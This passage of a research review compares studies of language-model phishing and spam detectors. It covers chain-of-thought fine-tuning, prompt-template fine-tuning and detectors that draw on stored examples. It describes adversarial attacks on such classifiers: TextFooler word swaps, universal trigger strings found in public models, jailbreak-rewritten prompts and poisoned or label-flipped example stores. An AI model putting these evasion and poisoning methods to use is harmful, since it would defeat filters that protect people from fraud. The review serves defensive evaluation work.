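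Even that difference may not come from the models' designs. Gemma's specialist, trained on Enron, had an accuracy of only 0.641 on that corpus, while its generalist reached 0.913 on the mixed test set. If that set had the same proportions as the corpora, more than half of it was Enron email, and the generalist must have scored at least about 0.85 on that part. Adding other kinds of mail to the training data is unlikely to improve Enron accuracy that much, so the specialist's training run probably went badly. Bobe and colleagues compared the models with one training configuration, which they chose after 24 trial runs, and report no repeated runs. They describe scores only for the trials that "successfully converged", so some apparently failed.

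### Scores after training on reasons

Bobe and colleagues also trained the generalists to identify warning signs before giving a label, which they call chain-of-thought fine-tuning. The nine signs included mismatched domains, requests for credentials, threats, and spelling errors. The table compares these models with the generalists trained on plain labels. All measures are averages over the two classes, weighted by class size, so recall equals accuracy.

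| Model | Training target | F1 | Accuracy and recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Label | 0.665 | 0.682 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasons, then label | 0.727 | 0.572 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Label | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reasons, then label | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Mistral 12B | Label | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| Mistral 12B | Reasons, then label | 0.757 | 0.744 | 0.784 |

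Mistral's F1 was lower when it was trained to give reasons (0.757) than when it was trained on plain labels (0.838), although Bobe and colleagues write that it was the only model that clearly benefited from reasoning. Its score was still the best of the three models trained on reasons, and higher than the 0.705 it scored without training.

Llama's F1 rose while its accuracy fell by 11 points. Its precision was 0.999, so almost every label it gave was correct, yet 43% of its answers counted as errors. With only two labels, wrongly choosing one lowers that label's precision, so this many wrong labels would have left precision far below 0.999. The most likely explanation is that most of the 43% contained no label that the scoring program could read. The only scoring rule that Bobe and colleagues describe counts an answer as wrong unless it begins with "SPAM" or "LEGIT", and a model trained to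 list warning signs first will often begin with something else. Llama may therefore have been right nearly every time its verdict was readable, although those emails may also have been the easier ones.

Formatting explains the other two results less well. An unreadable answer lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, and precision fell by 21 points for Gemma and eight for Mistral. If the same scoring applied to all three models, Gemma and Mistral gave more wrong labels after training on reasons.

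### Looking for the cause inside the model

Bobe and colleagues investigated why detectors fail by analysing the generalist Gemma model with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. SHAP compares the model's spam score with and without a word, for every combination of the other words, and averages the differences. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the software approximates the average by testing groups of words.

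Gemma misclassified as legitimate a security newsletter that the dataset labels as spam. The words "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the score towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". Other disagreements seem to come from errors in the dataset's labels. For example, SpamAssassin labels an advance-fee fraud as legitimate, but Gemma flagged it, partly because of the words "transaction" and "confidence". Bobe and colleagues conclude that the model learned to treat a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy.

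That is plausible, but the evidence is a few examples that an analyst chose. The analyst attributes the habit to Enron's narrow corporate style, although the analysed model had trained on all three corpora. A security newsletter with advertising is also debatable as spam, and it isn't phishing.

They also examined attention heads, the parts of a model that control how strongly each token draws on the others. They added one suspicious feature to a legitimate email and looked for heads whose pattern changed. One head in the sixth layer linked "Action Required" to "Dear Valued Customer". Another, in the second layer, treated a numerical web address as a unit and linked it to the word "here".

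Bobe and colleagues call this a direct causal link between a part of the model and a security feature. The patterns show that the heads respond to the added text, but not that the verdict depends on the heads. Testing that would require switching the heads off and checking whether the verdict changes. The patterns also can't show that fine-tuning created the detectors, because the study compared two emails, not the model before and after training.

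### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two studies differ in so many ways that their scores alone can't identify the cause.

| | Lin and colleagues | Bobe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights | 8 to 12 billion weights |
| Training emails | 1,000 from one collection | Tens of thousands from three corpora |
| Writer of the reasons | GPT-4o-mini, given the labels | Not named |
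| Test emails | The same collection, then others | Mixed, from the three training corpora |
| Best accuracy from labels alone | 0.822 | 0.913 |

Wrong labels could do more damage when each comes with a reason, because the model learns a false argument as well as the wrong label. For example, if an advance-fee fraud email is labeled "legitimate", the writer of the reason has to present a standard opening for fraud as ordinary correspondence.

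Bobe and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels by counting emails on which the Gemma generalist's confident verdict differed from the dataset's label. These made up 1% of SpamAssassin emails, 17% of Enron emails and 22% of those in the newer corpus. If SpamAssassin's labels are that much more accurate, this could help explain why explanations worked on SpamAssassin and failed on the mixture. But the estimate doesn't fit Gemma's test score. Its confident verdicts differed from 18% of the labels across the three corpora, many of them on emails it had trained on, while its accuracy of 0.913 on unseen emails means its verdicts differed from only about 9% of the labels there. No person has checked most of the disputed labels.

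The source of the reasons may matter too. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that large models without task-specific training often wrote reasons inconsistent with the label. In the first stage of that study's training, using more than around 100 examples from these models brought little further benefit, so Lin and colleagues' 1,000 explanations were probably enough.

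Experiments on other tasks suggest that the effect of training on reasons also depends on the task's difficulty. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without reasons before the answer. Including reasons raised accuracy on arithmetic by more than 40 points but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, mostly easier ones. Replacing the reasons with blank filler of the same length removed the harm, so the harm came from their content. Of 100 cases that only the model trained on reasons got wrong, 75 involved faulty or irrelevant reasoning and 23 involved a reason that merely restated the question.

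By that pattern, reasons should help little with SpamAssassin, where an SVM can reach 0.967. Lin and colleagues found large gains there, which suggests that their label-only training fell well short of what is possible with labels alone. Gemma reached 0.913 with labels alone, so adding reasons had less room to raise its score and more room to lower it.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, found a benefit that doesn't depend on difficulty. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations, and explanations improved its ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and task. Random words taken from the explanations also helped, though less than the real text. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, fitting their training examples more closely while doing worse on new ones. The extra words seem to have slowed this.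 Models overfit 1,000 emails more easily than tens of thousands, which may be another reason explanations helped Lin and colleagues' models more.

### A controlled test with the verdict first

The most carefully controlled comparison is in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), which trained a decoder with 400 million weights to label prompts sent to chatbots as safe or unsafe. Alderete and colleagues put the reason after the verdict, so it could influence the weights during training but could not change the answer in use. Ministral 3, an 8-billion-weight model, had written each reason after seeing the correct label. They trained each version up to 15 times with different random seeds and averaged the results, measured as balanced accuracy (the mean of the recall on each class).

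| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 80.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| The reason written for this prompt | 82.7% |

The fixed sentence added nothing, so a longer target did not help by itself. Training with reasons taken from other prompts produced about half of the gain, and the rest required reasons that fitted the prompt. These results are for LoRA. When Alderete and colleagues updated all the weights instead, reasons added 1.3 points, too little to distinguish reliably from chance.

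The experiment also casts doubt on Lin and colleagues' explanation for their poor label-only results. Its decoder was far smaller than any of their models, yet a one-word verdict worked about as well as a classification head. A small model can therefore learn from one-word targets, and LLaMA's collapse more likely came from how Lin and colleagues trained or scored it.

Even in a controlled study, an under-trained baseline can make reasons look more helpful than they are. Alderete and colleagues later halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the label-only decoder improved by 1.7 points. They did not retrain the version with reasons at that rate, so part of its four-point lead may come from the label-only decoder's poor initial learning rate. In *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, Feng (2026) found the opposite with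 a much smaller model that judged claims and questions about restaurants. Its F1, averaged over five labels, was highest when it trained on labels alone. However, the training targets differed in length, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons either.

None of these experiments used phishing emails, so they don't settle the disagreement, but they help explain it. Reasons can compensate for scarce data or weak label-only training, but they can hurt a detector that already does well with labels alone if it must write them first. Putting the verdict first removes that risk and lets a mail server stop generating text after one word. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work in which this order did better on every model and dataset tested. A developer who wants to know whether reasons help would also need to compare the detector with a label-only model trained at a well-chosen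 learning rate, and preferably with an SVM.

### Domain shift and deliberate evasion

Neither phishing study tested its detectors on emails written to evade them. The unfamiliar emails came from other mailboxes and other years. Phi-4-mini's accuracy of 0.908 on Enron is an average over such mail, but an attacker can look for the kinds of message among the 9% it misclassified and send only those.

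Failure under domain shift is therefore more informative about attacks than success. If a detector fails on ordinary mail from another source, an attacker may only need to imitate that source, but a detector that handles such mail well may still be vulnerable to changes no ordinary sender would make. For instance, Alderete and colleagues' trained models lost 8 to 23 points when prompts were written entirely in capitals.

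Bobe and colleagues' SHAP analysis suggests testing whether phishing written like a trade newsletter would evade their model. They state that the model fails when phishing adopts a professional tone, but their example is an actual newsletter, and they did not test any phishing rewritten in that tone. They also had Gemma search the corpora for text intended to mislead a language model. It flagged 4% to 7% of emails, but the flagged Enron emails they reviewed by hand were often jokes and chain letters, with phrases such as "forward this to 10 friends".

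Alderete and colleagues came closer to testing evasion, using a test set that mixed harmless requests with harmful ones rewritten to get past safety measures. On that set, training with reasons raised the LoRA decoder's balanced accuracy from 55.7% to 69.0%, but Ministral 3 reached 77.7% with only a prompt. On another set, made up of harmless prompts that looked harmful, training with reasons cut the decoder's false-alarm rate from 66% to 29%, while Ministral 3's was below 3%. Ministral 3 was about 20 times larger, and its general training data may have included the test sets. The rewritten requests came from an existing collection, so no attacker had adapted them to either model.

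## Fine-tuning through a prompt template

On ordinary test data, Alderete and colleagues' small decoder did about as well when trained to write a one-word verdict as with a classification head. The choice matters more under attack. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), Raman, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the same models both ways and then altered the test texts to mislead them. The models that answered by completing a prompt were about eight percentage points more accurate on the altered texts. The tasks involved news, film reviews and general questions, not phishing.

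### From a blank to a label

The method suits encoder models such as RoBERTa and BERT, which learned language largely by filling in hidden words. Instead of fitting a classification head, Raman and colleagues keep the layer that scores possible words and turn classification into another fill-in task. Applied to an email, the method has four steps:

1. A program adds a template with a blank to the email, such as "This email is ___."
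2. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for filling the blank.
3. Each class has one or more candidate words. The highest-scoring candidate sets the class's score for that template.
4. The program repeats this with other templates and averages the scores. The class with the higher average becomes the label.

With T templates, and zₜ(a) as the score of word *a* in template *t*, the score of class *c* is

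score(c) = (1/T) × Σₜ max zₜ(a), taken over the candidate words *a* of class *c*

Suppose a fake renewal notice from the town library asks readers to confirm their password. The scores below are invented.

| Template | "fake" | "fraud" | "real" | "genuine" | Phishing | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This email is ___. | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Category: ___ | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
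| Average | | | | | 5.2 | 4.5 |

Using the second template alone, the detector would let the notice through, but the average score is higher for phishing. An attacker would have to find words that shift the average, not just one template's score.

Training on labelled emails adjusts all the model's weights so that the words for the correct class score higher. Raman and colleagues used four templates and, in their main experiments, only the class name as a candidate word. They also applied the method to GPT-2, a decoder, by putting the blank at the end of the text so that the model fills it by predicting the next word.

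### Accuracy under attack

Three of the four attacks replaced whole words and the fourth misspelled them. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, first removes words one at a time to find those that most affect the model's output. Starting with the most influential, it tries near-synonyms of the same part of speech and accepts only those that keep the sentence close to the original on an automatic measure of meaning. The attacker must see the detector's scores and submit many versions of a message, which few phishers can do with a mail provider's filter.

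The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights, on three tasks: answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), sorting news by topic (AG News), and labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2).

| Task and test text | Classification head | Template | Template with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, unaltered | 80.6% | 82.0% | 81.1% |
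| BoolQ, TextFooler | 28.2% | 42.9% | 52.2% |
| BoolQ, misspellings | 42.9% | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| AG News, unaltered | 94.5% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 42.9% | 51.5% | 62.7% |
| AG News, misspellings | 76.8% | 82.7% | 86.6% |
| SST-2, unaltered | 93.6% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 40.2% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| SST-2, misspellings | 45.2% | 50.5% | 54.9% |

On BoolQ, TextFooler reversed about 65% of the correct answers from the model with a head, 48% of those from the template model, and 36% when the template model also had adversarial training. Across the four attacks and three tasks, the template gained an average of 8.1 points. It also beat the best earlier defences, which apply adversarial training to a model with a head, by about 3.5 points.

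The adversarial training in the last column is a version that takes relatively little compute. For each training text, it makes one small shift in the numbers that represent the words, in the direction that most increases the penalty. The model then trains on the shifted text with its correct label.

The GPT-2 results are weaker, which matters because Trad and Chehab's best phishing detector was a GPT-2 model with a classification head. On BoolQ, the template raised GPT-2's accuracy under TextFooler from 20.2% to 28.7%, but accuracy on unaltered text also rose, from 61.0% to 72.5%, so part of the gain came from learning the task better. On AG News, where both versions were equally accurate on unaltered text, the template raised accuracy under TextFooler from 27.6% to 31.4%, while adversarial training with a classification head reached 39.6%.

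Training with templates used about twice as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, while the earlier defences used five to ten times as much. In use, four templates took about 1.5 times as long per text as a classification head. A single template took 5% longer than the head and gave about half of the BoolQ gain, reaching 35.9% accuracy under TextFooler.

### Testing the causes

Raman and colleagues attribute the weakness of the usual method partly to the head's random starting weights. At the start of training, the head's output is close to noise, and adjusting the whole model to fit it can distort what the model learned in pretraining. RoBERTa's standard head has a large first layer of about 590,000 weights (768 × 768) and a small second layer that produces the class scores. The researchers varied this design and measured accuracy under TextFooler attacks.

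| Design | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard two-layer head | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| Head without the large layer | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| Small head fitted before the rest of the model trains | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| The same, with a large random layer added | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Pretrained word scores, taken at the start of the text instead of at a blank | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| One template | 35.9% | 48.6% |
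| Four templates | 42.9% | 51.5% |

The large random layer clearly hurts performance. Removing it helped on both tasks, and adding it to a head fitted in advance lowered the score by two to four points.

Their other explanation is that fine-tuning with a template continues the pretraining task, while fine-tuning with a head trains the model on a different one. To test this, they trained a RoBERTa model that had no pretraining. Its accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler was 11.7% with a template and 14.8% with a head, so the template no longer had an advantage. But this model also had no pretrained knowledge for a random head to distort, so the result would follow from either explanation.

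In the table, a single template scored within two points of the small head on both tasks, slightly lower on BoolQ and slightly higher on AG News. Avoiding the large random layer could therefore account for most of what a single template achieves, and averaging over several templates adds the rest. Raman and colleagues attribute the template model's lead over the small head to its match with pretraining, but they compare four averaged templates with one head. Averaging several small-head models would be fairer.

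The template's wording hardly mattered. Their four BoolQ templates, tested one at a time, scored between 35.9% and 38.5%, and a meaningless one, "Ruby emerald ___", scored 36.8%. Replacing the candidate words "true" and "false" with the names Jack and John lowered the four-template score by less than a point. Wording had a much larger effect on the untrained chat models in Trad and Chehab's experiment. With enough labelled examples, a model can learn to associate almost any word with a class.

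### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Swapping words in a passage can change the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer isn't always wrong. To check for this, Raman and colleagues showed 250 BoolQ passages to machine-learning graduate students. TextFooler had altered 167 of them, and each altered passage had misled the adversarially trained template model. The students answered correctly for 85% of the unaltered passages and 74% of the altered ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. They recognized 29% of the altered passages as altered and mistook 6% of the unaltered ones for altered.

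Some of the successful attacks were therefore unfair, and the model's true robustness is higher than its score. The same is probably true of the model with a head. The students saw no passages that had misled that model, so the study can't show whether excluding unfair attacks would narrow or widen the gap between the two methods.

A phishing email has to meet a different standard from a yes-or-no question. Clumsy synonyms may make the question unanswerable, but a victim may overlook them if the email still contains the request and the link. But replacing the one word that makes the request clear could ruin the fraud, even if the rest of the email reads perfectly.

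### Attacks that a template can make easier

A template keeps the detector close to the public model it started from, and an attacker can study that model freely. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched the public RoBERTa-large for short strings of tokens that disrupt its word predictions on ordinary text. They then inserted these strings into inputs for classifiers fine-tuned through templates, without using those classifiers in the search. Two of the classifiers' six tasks were detecting fake reviews and fake news.

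An attack succeeded if any of three strings reversed a correct label. The position-matched five-token strings succeeded on 49.9% of texts on average, compared with about 18% for random words. Against models with a classification head, strings found in a similar way succeeded on only 3% to 15% of texts, depending on the task, little better than random words. Fine-tuning with a head changed the model's internal representation so much that the strings lost most of their effect. This kind of change may therefore protect a model from strings prepared in advance, although it seems to leave the model open to word swaps.

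Xu and colleagues trained the template models on just 16 or 64 examples per class, and the attack weakened as they used more examples. They also tested a filter that deletes any word whose removal makes the text more predictable to GPT-2-large. On hate speech, it cut the success rate of the same kind of string from 51% to 18% but lowered ordinary accuracy by five points. *LinkPrompt* (2024) later introduced a search for strings that read more naturally, which are probably harder for this kind of filter to remove.

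In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) also found that templates do not reliably improve robustness to attack when labels are scarce. They trained ALBERT, another encoder, on 64 examples per class and tested it on adversarial texts that people had checked for validity.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial texts |
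|---|---|---|
| Head, 64 examples per class | 66.2% | 50.9% |
| One template, with examples in the prompt | 81.4% | 51.3% |
| Separate models for four templates, combined | 78.6% | 57.2% |
| Template models, with unlabelled texts added | 80.8% | 58.1% |
| Head, full training data | 91.7% | 59.3% |

Nookala and colleagues emphasise the relative loss of accuracy on adversarial texts, which was 37% with one template and 23% with a classification head trained on the same number of examples. However, the head started from a lower accuracy, and the two did equally well on the adversarial texts. Combining several templates clearly helped, which is consistent with the benefit Raman and colleagues found from averaging. Further training on unlabelled texts, with labels assigned by earlier versions of the model, helped about as much. The adversarial texts came from an existing collection, so an attack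 aimed at one of these models might reduce its accuracy more.

In prefix-tuning, the prompt consists of learned numbers instead of words. The developer freezes the model and trains only a short sequence of these numbers at the start of each layer. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022) tested this method on GPT-2-medium. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.5% to 16.6% under a synonym attack and to 8.8% under TextBugger, which can alter words and characters. Adversarial training raised the two scores to only 30.6% and 25.0%.

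This model had no classification head, so training through a prompt is not enough to make a model robust. The prefix does, however, consist of new weights. Yang and Liu did better by adjusting a second prefix for each batch of incoming texts, which brings the model's internal values closer to those it produces for correctly classified training examples. Accuracy rose to 50.4% and 46.7%, but the method needs extra computing whenever the model is used.

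### Models that have already been fine-tuned

Developers often start from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) examined ten pairs of models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In each pair, the later model was fine-tuned from the earlier one. They attacked both models in each pair with six methods. The later model was easier to mislead in all eight BERT-type pairs and harder to mislead in both ELECTRA-based pairs. The abstract gives the average rise in attack success as 12.6 points, and the results section gives 16.8 for the BERT-type pairs.

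ELECTRA's pretraining trains it to detect words that another model has replaced. Qin and colleagues suggest that this resembles practice against word substitution. But they attacked every model with reviews, whatever its task, and one of the two ELECTRA pairs screens for signs of suicide risk. Such a model may give nearly every film review the same label, which would make the label hard to change even if the model were not robust. Because it rests on only two pairs, the ELECTRA result is a better reason to run further tests than to choose that architecture.

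Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, isolated the effect of an extra training stage. They trained ten models on 600 examples of a task such as detecting political bias, either directly or after training on 12,000 examples of a related task. The extra stage raised the average success rate of two word-substitution attacks in 25 of 30 combinations of model and task. For RoBERTa-base on political bias, the rate rose from 35% to 45%. For Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, which have over two billion weights and were trained with LoRA, it fell on political bias but rose on hate speech and gender bias. A developer who adapts an existing spam filter to phishing therefore can't assume that it will remain as robust, even if its accuracy improves.

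### Larger models and phishing data

All of Raman and colleagues' models had fewer than a billion weights. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion weights and attacked them by replacing words. On SST-2, the attack reversed 77% of the correct answers from the 11-billion-weight T5, but only 16% of those from the 13-billion-weight Llama. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the attack also reversed 73% of the correct answers from the smallest T5, which has 60 million weights. Llama's advantage may partly reflect a weaker attack, which replaced about 9% of the words in its texts, compared with 20% in T5's.

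*Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (2024) drew on the template method to detect prompt injections more accurately, training the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a text is one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied a task closer to phishing, attacking models trained to recognise spam emails. Those models had classification heads, and the attacks added strings of tokens to the end of the email instead of replacing words. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) used a phishing classifier and included the misspelling attack from Raman and colleagues' experiments. These studies cover larger models, email and phishing separately, but none repeats the comparison between a head and a template.

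Raman and colleagues' scores under attack would not carry over to phishing even if the template's advantage did. They let the attacker change at most 10% of the words, or 30% on AG News, whereas a phisher can rewrite the whole email. The film-review sentences in SST-2 are short, so the 10% limit often means one or two words. With no defence, their RoBERTa model was 40.2% accurate on SST-2 under TextFooler, while a model of similar size in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) was 6.6% accurate. Different limits on the attack may account for much of that gap.

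Templates might help most where labelled phishing emails are scarce. On AG News, Raman and colleagues' template model needed only 5% of the training data to become about as robust as the model with a head trained on all of it. It also performed better under domain shift. After training on 1,000 examples from one of five review collections, it averaged 89.2% on the other four, compared with 86.7% for the model with a head. But the attack strings that Xu and colleagues found in the public model also work better when training data is scarce, so a mail provider with few labelled emails would need to test its detector against both kinds of attack.

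## Fine-tuning with labelled examples in the prompt

The prompts used in fine-tuning can also contain labelled examples. This method, called in-context fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights so that it learns to use the examples in its prompt. It is the most literal combination of prompting and fine-tuning. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that the method's success depends on how the developer chooses the examples. Poor choices produced models that ignored relevant examples or copied irrelevant ones.

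This method lets operators update a detector quickly. Suppose people start receiving fake emails about unpaid library fines. The operator of an ordinary fine-tuned detector has to collect examples, retrain the model and test it again. With in-context fine-tuning, the operator adds the first reported email to a store of labelled examples, and a search program puts it in the prompt when a similar email arrives. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a content filter of this kind, built at Meta, in *Class-RAG*. They estimate that an update to the store takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. However, anyone who can add or alter examples can influence the detector's verdicts.

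### Random and similar examples

Let x* be the email to classify and y* its correct label. Instead of log P(y* | x*), as in ordinary fine-tuning, in-context fine-tuning maximises the average over the training emails of

log P(y* | C, x*), where C = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)}

The *k* examples in C come from the same labelled collection as the target. Earlier studies mostly chose them at random, while some later studies chose the examples most similar to the target.

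Malu and colleagues compared the two methods using four Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. The models translated English into four languages, wrote database queries from questions (text-to-SQL) and converted requests in three languages into a formal notation (semantic parsing). None of these tasks is classification, so the results are only indirect evidence about phishing detection.

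At test time, each translation prompt contained five random examples, five examples similar to the target, or four random examples and one close match. In some prompts, the close match was a paraphrase of the target with the correct answer attached. The researchers plotted accuracy against the similarity of the closest example.

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened in-context learning. When the prompt contained an example similar to the text being translated, the models translated less well than they had before fine-tuning. Training with random examples in the prompt weakened in-context learning further. In nearly all of the 32 combinations of model, language and test set, accuracy barely changed with the similarity of the closest example. Random examples rarely help with the translation, so training on them does little to teach the model to use examples.

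Models trained with similar examples benefited from close matches, but they were usually weaker when the prompt contained none. They also sometimes copied an unrelated answer from an example in the prompt. One was asked to translate a sentence about side effects in clinical trials into Lithuanian and returned the translation of an example about lactose in tablets. Another was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group into Tamil and returned the translation of an example about a fire in an Iraqi prison. Similar examples did not cause this harm on text-to-SQL, because the collection was so small that even the most similar examples were often not very similar.

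### Mixing the examples

Malu and colleagues' remedy is to vary how closely the examples resemble the target. For each training target, their program draws *k* between 0 and 5 and builds the prompt as follows:

1. With probability 0.5, it picks *k* examples at random.
2. With probability 0.25, it picks the *k* examples most similar to the target.
3. With probability 0.25, it picks one example by a draw that favours similar ones, and the rest at random.
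4. In one in ten of the prompts from the first two steps, it replaces an example with a paraphrase of the target, paired with the target's correct answer.
5. It shuffles the examples.

Models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity. They outperformed models trained with similar examples mainly when the prompt contained a very close match. That comparison favours them somewhat, because some of those test prompts contained paraphrases and only this method used paraphrases in training.

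The paraphrases also seem to matter more than the third step, since without them the method did no better than a simple mixture of random and similar prompts. The experiments don't show a benefit from mixing close and distant examples within one prompt, although Malu and colleagues argue that this teaches a model to judge each example separately. Paraphrases can also lower accuracy. When the researchers added one for every training target and always picked the most similar examples, accuracy fell sharply on targets without a close match.

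### Three probes

Malu and colleagues measured three scores throughout training to see what each kind of training changed. Here, ŷ is the model's answer with examples in the prompt, and ŷ₀ is its answer without any. K measures the similarity of two inputs, and sim measures the similarity of two outputs. Each score is an average over test targets.

| Probe | Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
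| Learning in the weights | Random | sim(ŷ, ŷ₀) |
| Learning from the prompt | A paraphrase with the correct answer, and random ones | Σ K(x*, xⱼ) sim(ŷ, yⱼ) / Σ K(x*, xⱼ) |
| Blind copying | The same, with the answers shuffled so that none matches its input | Highest sim(ŷ, yᵢ) among answers not attached to the paraphrase |

With random examples, the second score fell steadily during training. Similar examples gave the lowest first score and the highest copying score of the three methods. The mixed method kept the first two scores high and the copying score low.

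The first score measures only whether random examples change the answer. A model that ignored its prompt and was always wrong would also score well, so the score is meaningful only alongside accuracy. The copying score wouldn't work for a phishing detector because there are only two labels. Several examples in a prompt usually share a label, and a detector that repeats it may have copied it or judged the email correctly.

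### A phishing store with good and bad matches

Suppose the store contains the fake email about library fines, labelled "phishing". If a reworded copy arrives, the search finds the stored email and adds it to the prompt. The stored email may be of little help to a detector trained with random examples, but a detector trained on the mixture should be more likely to flag the copy.

Now suppose the next email is a genuine notice about a parking permit, and the fake fine is still the nearest example because both mention a payment. A detector trained only with similar examples might repeat the label "phishing", much as the word "Iraq" misled the translation model. A detector trained on the mixture would have been trained to answer when the examples don't help.

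Following a close example becomes a weakness if someone has labelled the fake fine "legitimate", because a phishing detector that copied that label would let the fraud through. Malu and colleagues treat the same behaviour as proper in-context learning in the copying probe, where the paraphrase has a wrong answer attached and the model gives that answer.

Nearly identical sentences usually have nearly identical translations, but a phishing email can be nearly identical to a legitimate one. A fraudster can copy the library's genuine reminder and change only the link. The closest example in the prompt is then a legitimate email, and a model that copies its label will miss the phishing email. Training with paraphrases that always share the target's label could make this mistake more likely. A developer could add pairs of emails that differ only in the sender or link and have opposite labels,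 but Malu and colleagues' experiments don't test that.

### Detectors that use stored examples

Class-RAG closely resembles such a phishing detector. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe. For each incoming prompt, a search finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, so the model can't reach a verdict by counting labels. In the training targets, the verdict comes before the reason, and in use the model outputs only the verdict.

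They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. On prompts from a collection not used in training, Class-RAG's score rose from 0.229 to 0.791 after they added 1,691 examples to its store, without retraining. Averaged over ordinary prompts and eight kinds of altered text, the score rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with 212 new examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691.

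This is good evidence that a trained model can use new examples, but the test favoured the method. Many of the new examples came from the same collection as the test prompts, and all the safe prompts in that collection were image captions. The examples may have helped the model recognise captions more than harm. Chen and colleagues also didn't retrain a model on the new examples, so their results don't show how much accuracy an operator would lose by choosing the faster method over retraining.

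*CyberCane* (2026) reports a stricter test, using a detector that compares incoming mail with an index of known phishing emails. Adding up to 50 newer phishing emails to the index raised recall by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers had excluded additions that nearly duplicated a test email, and the phishing that the detector still missed resembled none of the new examples. A real mail provider might gain more, since attackers send many versions of the same message, but probably only in detecting versions of scams already reported.

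Dalmiere, Auriol and colleagues (2025), in *In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails*, instead used examples to identify which of 40 psychological techniques, such as flattery or time pressure, a phishing email contains. For each technique, they gave GPT-4o-mini a definition, labelled examples and the email, and asked for a yes or no. The model had no task-specific training. The examples came from 284 French phishing emails, plus 81 synthetic ones for techniques that were rare in real mail.

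On 100 test emails, all of them phishing, accuracy averaged 0.76 across the 21 more common techniques, weighted by how often each occurred. According to the published counts, always giving the more common answer for each technique would have scored about 0.73 by the same measure. Performance varied widely by technique. The model found flattery in 37 of the 40 emails that contained it, with six false alarms, but it found threats in only 12 of 29. For time pressure, it caught 13 of 17 and raised 16 false alarms. The scores may be too high, because GPT-4o-mini had also proposed the labels for the test emails, which one expert then reviewed. A list of techniques could help an analyst explain a phishing email, but the experiment doesn't show that it would help a detector recognise one.

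Security researchers have rarely tested systems like these against attacks. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviews 18 sources on fraud, scams and phishing and finds that most lack adversarial testing. Most of the evidence on corrupted examples therefore comes from other tasks.

### Wrong labels in the store

Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG with every label in its store reversed and the explanations removed. The verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which had already taught it to recognise harmful content.

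If a phishing detector behaved the same way, corrupt examples would cause more false alarms than missed phishing. An attacker could still use those false alarms to block a company's genuine mail. But general safety training probably teaches a model less about fake invoices than about violent or sexual content, so the detector might have less protection against a false "legitimate" label.

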